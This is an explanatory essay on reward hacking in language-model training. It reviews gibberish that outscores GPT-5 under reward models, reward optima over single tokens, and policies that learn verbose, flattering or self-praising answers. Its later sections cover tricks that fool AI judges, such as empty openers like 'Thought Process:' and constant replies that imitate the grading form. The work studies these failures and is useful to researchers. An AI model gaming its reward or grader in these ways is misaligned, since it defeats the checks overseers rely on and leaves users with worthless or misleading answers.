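The gibberish scores an average of 26.3 points higher than the GPT-5 answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means a rater would choose the GPT-5 answer about four times in a trillion. No collection of human comparisons could justify such confidence, even if the GPT-5 answers had scored higher.

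Before training, the scrambled responses averaged −18.15, which is worse than random tokens, and about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The scramble stayed the same throughout, so the rise of almost 62 points came entirely from changes in what the language model wrote. For reinforcement learning to produce this rise, the reward model must have scored some gibberish higher than other gibberish in a way that led step by step to the final scores.

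Zhang and colleagues also truncated responses from the mismatched variant to test how length affected the score. The shortest pieces averaged below zero. Longer ones had modest positive averages, still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but the average jumped above 30 at the full 2,048. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the reward model responds to the pattern only when it is long enough. The test can't rule out that something in the last 256 tokens matters more than length, since the language model had been rewarded only for complete responses. But the high score clearly doesn't build up steadily from a small error in each repeated fragment.

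These results establish claim (a) for both reward models. They come close to establishing claim (b), but the comparison somewhat favoured the gibberish, which was optimised at length against the reward model that scored it, whereas GPT-5 wrote one answer per prompt without seeing any scores. Keeping the best of thousands of GPT-5 answers for each prompt would raise the average above 17.48. It would have to rise by 26 points to match the gibberish, which seems unlikely, but nobody reports having tried.

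On claim (c), the experiment shows that alien responses can outscore very good ones, but not that the reward model's highest-scoring input is alien. The search scrambles everything it tries, so it can hardly find a well-written story, however high one might score. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to find readable responses that reward models overrate, and some readable text might score above 44.

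### Every possible one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because every possible one-token answer was scored, the search could not miss the highest-scoring one. The reward models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. These include pieces of computer code, emoji, blank spaces and control tokens as well as words, so an alien answer could have scored highest.

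The highest-scoring answers were all sensible. "Love", with varying capitals and spacing, came first in eight of the ten models, "life" in one and "freedom" in one. Claim (b) therefore fails for all ten models on this question when the answer is limited to a single token.

The paper looks most closely at two small models from the same developer. In the Gemma-based model's ranking, "love" was followed by "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, followed by "love", "life", "connection" and "imagination". It gave "freedom" a score of 3.36, compared with an average of −6.78 for the tokens that all ten models share. Many of the lowest scores, around −11, went to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse".

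An 8-billion-parameter model was a partial exception. It ranked "love" first but put the end-of-text control token second, ahead of "life" and "happiness". Its top 20 also included "InterruptedException", the name of an error in the Java programming language. Some alien answers therefore outscored good ones, though none outscored "love".

Christian and colleagues also had the models score about 7,500 things, people and concepts as answers to a request for the greatest single thing, person or concept. The items came from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two items they rank higher. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, one scored "Sports bra" highest, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. These optima are odd but not gibberish. The volunteers' favourite was "Universe", which the models ranked 320th on average.

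The models' rankings of these items had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55 with each other. Ignoring ties, this means that two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. The average correlation with the volunteers' rankings was 0.29, which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, so some of the disagreement with them doesn't reflect flaws in the reward models. The models' disagreement with each other is stronger evidence of a flaw, since developers treat them as measures of much the same thing.

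### Love, freedom and the base model

Some of this disagreement predates the preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models on 54 prompts about the best and worst things. On the positive prompts, the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills". The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, changing only the starting language model, the split appeared again and was hard to train away.

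The same thing had happened with the two small models from one developer, which learned from the same preference data but had different optima. The comparisons were compatible with either "love" or "freedom" at the top, and inductive bias from pretraining decided between them. This is a real example of Yudkowsky's argument that labels don't determine a category, though a mild one because both answers are reasonable. An inherited bias can also be helpful, since a language model that has read a lot of human writing may be much less likely than one without pretraining to learn an absurd boundary for "good answer".

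### Words that score low whatever the question

The lowest-scoring answers show a different kind of error. In the small Gemma-based model, "blacks" ranked near the bottom of the list for the greatest thing ever, among slurs and words for violent crimes. In the small Llama-based model, "homosexuals" scored lower than almost every fragment of code. The EloEverything volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

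When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring short answers in the Gemma-based model, "Jews" turned up both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. A low score would be right for the second question, but the word scored low on both, so the score seems to depend on the word more than on the question. The researchers suspect that the training comparisons mention such groups mostly in offensive responses, which raters reject, but the paper does not test this explanation. If they are right, the reward models have made the same kind of mistake as the network in Yudkowsky's tank story.

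These errors aren't exploits, since a policy gains nothing from writing text that scores badly. They could still do harm in training by teaching a policy to avoid mentioning the groups. Several models also made the opposite error, which a policy could exploit. They gave high scores to "depends", "subjective" or "impossible" as answers to both the best-thing and the worst-thing questions. Evasive answers like these are a mundane exploit, because people do like caution in moderation.

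### Longer strings

There are too many possible long answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search on the small Gemma-based model. The search starts from a string, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, and makes the swaps that help.

The highest-scoring three-token answer to the greatest-thing question was "LIFE" with a pair of asterisks before it and a full stop after it, which scored 9.4. "LOVE" scored about 4.6 on its own and 9.0 between two pairs of asterisks, a common way of marking bold type. Bold type, or part of the code for it, apparently added about as much to the score as the word itself.

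The researchers then dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever. Starting from a row of x's, the search found a string that scored 9.7, beginning "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and ending "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The string is clearly not a good answer, but it is on the subject, mentions love, and has a friendly tone. It resembles the patterned baseball more than the static. The lowest-scoring strings the search could find, at around −17, consisted mainly of code fragments.

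Another gradient-guided search found even less. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) optimised strings of 133 tokens against Starling 7B, an open reward model, for 1,000 rounds. The best string scored 2.24, while ordinary responses from a Llama chat model averaged 0.33. Kwa and colleagues considered this a small gain. They also scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens. Those scores formed a single cluster skewed slightly towards the high end, though one outlier left open the possibility of more extreme values.

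Zhang and colleagues may have found so much more because they attacked different reward models, allowed 2,048 tokens, or trained a language model on 10,000 prompts instead of swapping tokens. A token-swapping search can stall once no available swap improves the score. Length probably matters, because Zhang and colleagues' responses scored badly when cut to a few hundred tokens. None of the three teams changed these factors one at a time. A failed search is weak evidence that a reward model has no alien optima, since a better search may find them.

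### Typical gibberish and exceptional gibberish

Strange input generally scores badly. In the gibberish experiment, random tokens averaged well below GPT-5's answers on both reward models, and code fragments ranked at the bottom in several of the one-token rankings. Someone who tested a reward model on noise would conclude that it handles noise well.

That conclusion would be true of typical noise, but it wouldn't tell us what an optimiser could find. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^10,460 different strings of 2,048 tokens. Suppose that only one in 10^1,000 is gibberish that outscores GPT-5. A random sample would almost certainly not contain one, yet more than 10^9,000 of them would exist. Yudkowsky had this situation in mind when he asked for a boundary that excludes every molecular smiley.

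A one-token answer leaves little room for exceptional patterns, which is probably why the exhaustive search found "love" and the longer search found "BrowserAnimationModule". The earlier Skywork model in the exhaustive search, also built on Llama, ranked "life" and "love" highest, yet its successor gave enormous scores to gibberish. Sensible short optima don't guarantee sensible long ones. They are still evidence against the crudest version of the smiley-face case, in which the machine learns a category so arbitrary that all its best examples are absurd.

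The optima look more sensible when the search has to stay near plausible inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that penalising extreme pixel values made their images more recognisable and lowered confidence only slightly. Christian and colleagues describe a similar case with text in their 2026 paper. The logarithm of the ratio between two language models' probabilities for a token can serve as a reward score, but they found that it can give extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities, so that a token counted only if at least one model might produce it. The highest-scoring token in their comparison of Llama with Gemma was then "Freedom", and "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark.

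## What do language models produce when they exploit a reward model in training?

The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 came from a search that never had to produce sensible text at any point. Ordinary training runs start from a policy that already writes sensibly. Researchers and developers have described the output of several such runs. Most of it is readable, and some would pass as good work if a reader saw only one response. The rest ranges from odd verbal habits to badly broken English.

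Much of the recent evidence comes from AI judges that grade with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. For a question about headaches, a rubric might give points for mentioning dehydration and for explaining when to see a doctor. The judge checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

### Length, completeness and reassurance

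Stiennon and colleagues wanted Reddit summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and their policies learned to write longer summaries within that limit. Length explained about a third of their larger policy's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, raters still preferred this policy's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, down roughly five percentage points.

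Some of the extra length was useful. The policies improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary included, and longer summaries have room for more. The reward model also correctly predicted that its raters would like these summaries. Length becomes an exploit only when a policy keeps adding it after it has stopped helping.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a policy that had gone past that point. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a judge that applied the rubrics fairly accurately. Three leading AI models then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but chose the starting policy's on 78.4% when they weren't.

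On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% depended on whether the answer was correct or avoided a fault. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. A rubric can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by changing the rubric weights and retraining. Their comparisons also rely on AI models, which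 may share a bias for or against long answers.

The policy could also gain points when a less accurate judge credited criteria that its answers didn't meet. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

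They sorted 53,447 of these errors by type. In 36%, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it had credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it had accepted something merely related to what the criterion asked for. These proportions barely changed during training. The policy seems to have earned more and more credit for vague or incomplete answers without its answers becoming stranger. However, the categories describe the judge's mistakes, and a strange answer could fall into any of them.

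### Conversation that nobody would have

The exploits were more obvious in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, where Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. The judge, which used the same model, compared each predicted line with what the person actually said. It awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

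The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a policy that answered directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first. Two people then chose between predicted and real lines without knowing which was which. They chose the starting policy's lines over the real ones 36.5% of the time, but never chose lines from either policy trained against the judge.

Gandhi and colleagues list the exploits they saw:

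- very long replies, including monologues full of tangential worries
- repeated affirmations and excessive politeness
- clarifying questions that nobody needed to ask
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns in the conversation
- several alternative replies in one line, with the alternatives in brackets

The scoring rule helps explain most of these. A policy can't predict exactly what the person said next, but a longer reply is more likely to include it. Bracketed alternatives let the policy make several guesses at once. Repeating an earlier turn probably scores well because real replies often refer to what someone has just said.

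After the researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, the policy found others. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

### Goblins and wedding parties

Other exploits are habits that become strange through repetition. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. ChatGPT used the creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's staff thought a single "little goblin" could be charming, but the habit became hard to miss with later models.

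OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. In training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the personality's playful style. The company compared responses to the same tasks with and without words for creatures such as goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to be higher for responses that contained these words.

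The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions rose in responses written with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without them. OpenAI thinks the habit then spread further because developers reuse the model's own writing as training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It does not say whether the original reward came from a trained reward model or an AI judge.

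Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such habits in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a rubric judge and added a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was a favoured word or phrase, a rigid format, a kindly closing phrase or praise for the response itself. They tried each feature on a set of medical prompts and a set of general instructions.

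The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It overused "empower" in one run and "feel free" in another. In others it added a postscript explaining how well it had answered. Training without a bonus raised the policy's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues chose which features to reward, so their results show how readily a policy adopts a rewarded habit, but not which habits judges reward by accident. Self-praise also occurs without a planted bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fooled rubric judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

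The best-known example of a policy settling on one topic is anecdotal. The essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* retells a story from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Researchers there accidentally over-optimised a policy against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever story they asked the policy to continue, it ended up describing a wedding party. The plot usually led there in a reasonable way, but in at least one case the policy ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The prompts all came from a collection of fiction. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

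The sentiment model may have been correct here, since weddings are happy occasions and text about them is positive. It may have scored weddings higher than other happy events, but even a perfect measure of sentiment would score some subject highest, and a policy that maximised it would write about that subject every time. This resembles the failure Yudkowsky expected from a perfect smile recogniser.

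Of the exploits in this section, the wedding parties also most closely resemble the tiling in the smiley-face case. Each story is acceptable on its own, but the policy produces the same thing everywhere. A reward model that scores one story at a time cannot penalise this repetition.

Repetition alone isn't proof of an exploit. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes an OpenAI model that gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time it was asked "are bugs real?" and often chose 97 when asked for a random number. The essay originally attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its author added a correction after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way.

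### Summaries in broken English

The strangest published text from ordinary training comes from the policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained to about 250 nats. *Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes from one of its summaries: "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy at work now pls halp". The policy used much the same template for every post, with misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise".

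This text follows a pattern. Leaving out small words makes room for more content in a short summary, which may be why the summaries kept the gist of the posts. Reddit users who ask for advice want something changed and want help, so the template suits almost any such post. The swearing and misspellings are harder to explain, though they were probably outside the reward model's training distribution.

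### What makes an exploit alien?

Under the smiley-face prediction's definition, a response is alien if a reader would reject it at a glance. It is mundane if it exaggerates something people value. This table also records whether anyone would have predicted the response, because developers can guard against a predictable exploit before training starts. All the answers are judgements, and some are debatable.

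| Exploit | Rejected at a glance? | Exaggerates something people value? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, fact-filled medical answers | No | Yes, completeness | Yes |
| Monologues and constant reassurance in dialogue | Yes, as a line of conversation | Yes, detail and kindness | Yes |
| Bracketed alternatives in dialogue | Yes | No | Perhaps, from the scoring rule |
| Postscripts praising the answer | Sometimes | No | Yes |
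| Goblins | Not from one response | Yes, playfulness | Playfulness, but not goblins |
| Wedding parties | Not from one story | Yes, happiness | Happy stories, but perhaps not weddings |
| Over-optimised summaries | Yes | Partly, coverage | No |

The tests give conflicting results for most of these outputs. A long, reassuring monologue is absurd as the next line of a casual conversation, but it exaggerates qualities that people like in a listener. Self-praise doesn't exaggerate any quality of the answer, but it looks like ordinary boasting and is easy to predict.

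Whether a reader immediately notices something wrong also depends on how many responses they see. A single goblin joke or wedding ending looks normal, and only a large collection looks wrong. Wang and colleagues found the same with automated monitors. Some of their monitors judged a few responses from each of 16 points in training, taking each point separately. These monitors flagged nothing in three of the six runs with exploits. A detector that compared early responses with late ones found an exploit in all six.

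Whether a reader notices an exploit also depends on what they know. A doctor might quickly spot a false claim in a long medical answer that a patient would find thorough. Exploits that are hard to notice can do more harm than obvious ones, since nobody would act on a summary ending "pls halp".

Whether an output was predictable depends on how precise the prediction has to be. Anyone could have guessed that a reward for playfulness would produce too many jokes, but probably nobody would have named goblins. The molecular smiley itself does not look very alien by this test, because Yudkowsky predicted it. It also arguably exaggerates smiles, which people value. Of the three tests, only rejection at a glance clearly marks it as alien, so that test is the most relevant to claim (c), that the highest-scoring inputs are alien. The other two are more useful for deciding what developers could have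 prevented.

By that test, the over-optimised summaries and some of the dialogue exploits are alien in style. None of them is as meaningless as the optimised gibberish, although some policies trained against AI judges have collapsed to near-empty answers.

### Two readings of the mundane exploits

On one reading, these cases show that the errors of reward models and AI judges stay close to human concepts. They overvalue completeness, kindness or good cheer, which people do want, and the policy produces too much of them. Even the wedding-party policy, which nobody meant to optimise so hard, produced something most people would recognise as happy.

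Two of the experiments support this reading because training continued well after the exploits appeared. Gandhi and colleagues used only a weak KL penalty and trained until the scores levelled off. They describe the results as verbose and overfriendly, and don't mention gibberish. Mahmoud and colleagues saw many more errors by the end of training with the weaker judge, but the proportions of each type were almost the same as at the start. If policies naturally moved from mundane exploits to alien ones, that shift could have appeared in these runs.

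The other reading is that the published exploits show only where developers stopped. Developers don't want to release a policy that has begun to write nonsense, and researchers have little reason to continue a run after its output becomes useless. Stiennon and colleagues got the broken English from a policy they optimised more than ten times as far as their final ones. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words, filtered the training data and retired the Nerdy personality, so we don't know what the goblin references would have become with further training. The public knows about the wedding parties only because someone told the story.

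Stopping early is becoming easier. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the policy's responses every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from a different model family, to measure how much the training judge overrates them. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. It compares the probability the policy assigns to an answer with and without the rubric in view, and it peaked within 100 steps of the point where stronger judges rated the policy's answers highest. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. If such methods work, developers will have even fewer opportunities to see what a policy does long after it has started exploiting its judge.

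Selective publication could also favour reports of strange failures, which make better stories than dull ones. OpenAI wrote about the goblins partly because they were funny. Many researchers would be interested if a policy began to produce fluent nonsense in an important training run, so the scarcity of such reports is some evidence that this doesn't happen often, at least in runs that people read closely.

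The two readings are compatible if the first is about the policies that developers normally train and the second is about outputs further from what those policies produce. The documented exploits are mostly mundane within the range where training is still useful. The gibberish experiments show that some alien errors do outscore good answers, so a broader version of the first reading, that reward models have no such errors, is false.

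The over-optimised summaries are the best evidence about what lies between useful training and those errors. They come from only one policy and a reward model built in 2020, but they suggest that text gets stranger as a policy moves further from its starting point. Researchers could test whether this holds generally by training several policies against current reward models until long after quality has peaked, and publishing text samples and scores from every stage.

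## What happens when the scorer is another language model?

Rubric judges check a response against a list of criteria. A simpler kind of AI judge, used in training on questions with known answers, checks it against a single reference answer. The judge's prompt contains the question, the policy's response and the reference answer. The judge should write YES if the response's final answer matches the reference and NO if it doesn't. The policy earns a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. Developers use these judges because fixed rules often fail to match answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

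One might expect a language-model judge to reject absurd responses more reliably than a scalar reward model does, because the judge is given the correct answer and can follow written instructions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave general-purpose judges a prompt that told them to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A language model would presumably say no if asked directly whether a colon solves an equation.

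A language-model judge also has a scalar score, as a reward model does. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a judge that answers in one word writes YES if the YES logit is higher than the NO logit. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) therefore treats the verdict as the sign of the gap between them, the YES logit minus the NO logit. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of YES is 1 / (1 + e^−gap), the same formula that converts a difference in reward-model scores into a preference. The policy earns the full reward for any text that moves the gap above zero.

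Under a yes-or-no reward, a worthless response can't outscore a correct one on the same question, because neither can get more than 1. But training raises the policy's average reward over many questions, including some it can't solve, so worthless responses can still score higher on average than real attempts. Suppose a policy that tries to answer every question solves 60% of them and the judge grades it accurately. Its average reward is 0.6. A policy that always writes the same worthless phrase averages 0.9 if the judge accepts that phrase 90% of the time. In this respect the judge is closer than a scalar reward model to Yudkowsky's smile recogniser, because the phrase only has to be accepted, just as a molecular smiley only had to count as a smile.

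### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs went wrong. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and the judge was the 72-billion-parameter model in the same series. They trained the policy on 30,000 questions with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply.

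They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. Twelve similar phrases, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", made up another 5%. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

In this run, ordinary reinforcement learning turned a policy that wrote sensible text into one that gave almost every question the same empty answer. This supports claim (d), that real optimisation reaches bad optima. It also resembles the tiling in the smiley-face case more closely than the wedding parties do, since each wedding story was still a story. The researchers' comparison run did not collapse, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

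### Ten near-empty responses

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad problems, and two general reasoning benchmarks.

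The table shows each judge's average false-positive rate across all ten responses and five benchmarks, and its highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark. The last column shows Cohen's kappa for the judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers written by a language model. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
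|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
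| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

The most successful response varied by judge. Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space as the answer to 95% of the Olympiad problems. GPT-4o rarely accepted a comma, but accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for more than half of the grade-school problems. Small changes of wording often worked too. GPT-4o accepted six phrases similar to the English openers, found by searching a collection of 1.5 million short texts, for an average of 26% of the grade-school problems.

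A model's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how often it would accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The graders were five of the researchers, and they graded real attempts at the questions, not empty answers such as a lone colon.

Larger judges weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 series, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its agreement with people was barely better than chance. The rate was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low again at 7 and 14 billion, and high at 32 and 72 billion. This doesn't fit Hibbard's expectation that better recognisers would be harder to fool, although these were all general-purpose models that hadn't been trained to grade.

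### Why would a judge accept an empty answer?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the question themselves, find that their own answer matches the reference, and write YES without properly comparing the response with either. The researchers occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the grade-school problems, from 78.7% to 2.8% on a set of high-school problems, and from 54.0% to zero on the Olympiad problems. But on one of the general-reasoning benchmarks it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the judge must sometimes accept empty answers for another reason.

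The Llama judges are also hard to explain this way. A judge that accepts empty answers because it has solved the question should accept fewer of them on questions it can't solve. Qwen2.5-72B did accept fewer on the Olympiad problems than on the grade-school ones. But Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of empty answers on the Olympiad problems and 79% on the grade-school ones, and a model of that size is unlikely to have solved most of the Olympiad problems.

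As a possible remedy, Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before giving its verdict, and took the majority verdict from five attempts. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On the grade-school problems, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Writing out its reasoning may have let it solve problems that it couldn't solve in a single step, though the researchers did not test this.

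Li and colleagues observed something similar in training. They used General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning, to reward a small policy on mathematics problems, and all five runs collapsed. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one in its reasoning and then approved the response, even though its default prompt tells it not to solve the question.

Their other explanation is geometric. In three judges, the strings that changed the verdict tended to shift the judge's internal state in a common direction, from NO towards YES. But they examined only strings that had already succeeded, and any string that changes the verdict must move the state that way to some extent. They describe the pattern without claiming that it causes the verdict to change.

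### Imitating the grading form

Other worthless responses score well because the judge fails to identify which text it is supposed to grade. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that give the same reply to every request, and entered them in three benchmarks that rank chatbots automatically. The judge was a GPT-4 model from late 2023.

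The first attempts used replies written to sound persuasive. Some claimed to meet every criterion for a good answer, and one ordered the judge to choose it. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4, the reported persuasive replies won less than 1% of the time.

A different constant reply won 76.8% of the time after the benchmark's usual length correction. It copied the layout of the judge's grading form and contained a made-up request with blank answers. The judge apparently treated this material as the real comparison. The researchers then added a prefix found by trial and error on requests from outside the benchmarks.

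| Benchmark | Constant reply | Constant reply with prefix | Best verified chatbot, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-corrected win rate) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The judge and the chatbots are long out of date, so these scores are only of historical interest, but the contrast between the two kinds of reply is still informative. The successful reply had none of the qualities of a good answer, even in exaggerated form. It won because it resembled the text around the answer.

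The same layout hardly worked on Llama 3 judges, winning 2.9% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Zheng and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that these models were worse at following instructions and so less likely to follow misleading ones. After a much longer search for a prefix, the reply won about 95% of the time with both judges, so weaker instruction-following gave little protection against an optimiser.

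They also tried two defences. The first kept the exact wording of the grading form secret and published only paraphrases. A prefix developed on the paraphrases still won 92% of the time when a Llama 3 judge used the secret original. The second filtered out text to which a language model assigned a low probability, but the plain version of the reply was probable enough to pass.

### Strings that a policy might write

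Unlike a chatbot developer who wants to cheat, a policy in training normally can't see the grading form. It has to produce a successful response by chance before reinforcement learning can make that response more common. Li and colleagues therefore looked for strings that a language model would be fairly likely to write. They gave each of six general-purpose judges a question, followed by a cue that a solution comes next, and collected the judge's most probable continuations of up to seven tokens. They then replaced the response with each continuation and kept those that made the judge write YES.

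The researchers used perplexity to measure how natural their strings were. A string has a perplexity of 100 if the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. For each question, the most natural of their strings had a perplexity between about 1 and 100, while strings found by a gradient-guided search had perplexities in the millions or higher. A three-token string with a perplexity of 10 should turn up once in 1,000 samples. At 100 it should turn up once in a million, and at a million, once in 10^18. Many of the researchers' strings are therefore far more likely to turn up in training than those from the gradient-guided search, but some would still be rare in a short run.

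The six judges and four question sets made 24 combinations. In 22 of them, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that fooled the judge. This is an upper limit, because a question counts if any string in a large collection works. With Llama 3.3 70B on the high-school problems, the most effective string worked on 32.7% of questions, the top 70 together covered 71%, and all 936 covered 99.85%. Across nearly all the combinations, the median rate for a single string was 30.3%.

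The rates were lower when the researchers added the string to the end of a wrong solution than when the judge saw no answer at all. Counting any successful string, they were 58% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for two specialised judges.

Some of the strings imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat, or the labels on the grading form. Others were ordinary text. Deleting suspicious symbols would therefore protect Omni-Judge but not Qwen3-30B, a newer general-purpose judge. When Li and colleagues discarded every string with a recognisable marker, label or verdict word, Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, while Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday word of acknowledgement, followed by a comma, made Qwen3-30B accept 50% to 87% of responses, depending on the benchmark.

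### What kind of exploit is an empty answer?

These responses are alien in the sense that a person would reject them at a glance. Nobody would accept a colon as the solution to an equation. They also don't exaggerate anything people value, unlike the long medical answers and the reassuring monologues.

Some of these exploits are easy for a policy to reach, unlike the optimised gibberish, which took a long search to find. Language models already begin real solutions with openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", so a policy only has to stop after the opener. An alien exploit can therefore be close to ordinary text, and how strange it looks to a reader is a poor measure of how far a policy has to move to reach it.

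The openers seem closest to the molecular smiley, because they contain the first words of a solution and omit the rest. The comparison fits less well for a blank space, which contains no part of a solution, and for the constant chatbot reply, which imitates a format rather than an answer.

A judge that accepts a blank space because it has solved the question itself has failed to apply its idea of a correct answer to the response, rather than learned a distorted idea that includes blank spaces. The same is true of a judge that grades a counterfeit comparison. Yudkowsky's recogniser, by contrast, does examine the smiley and classifies it as a smile. The judges' failures are therefore good evidence that optimisation can settle on worthless output, but weaker evidence for his explanation that the learned category has the wrong boundary. The difference hardly matters for the policy's training,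 because the policy receives the same reward either way.

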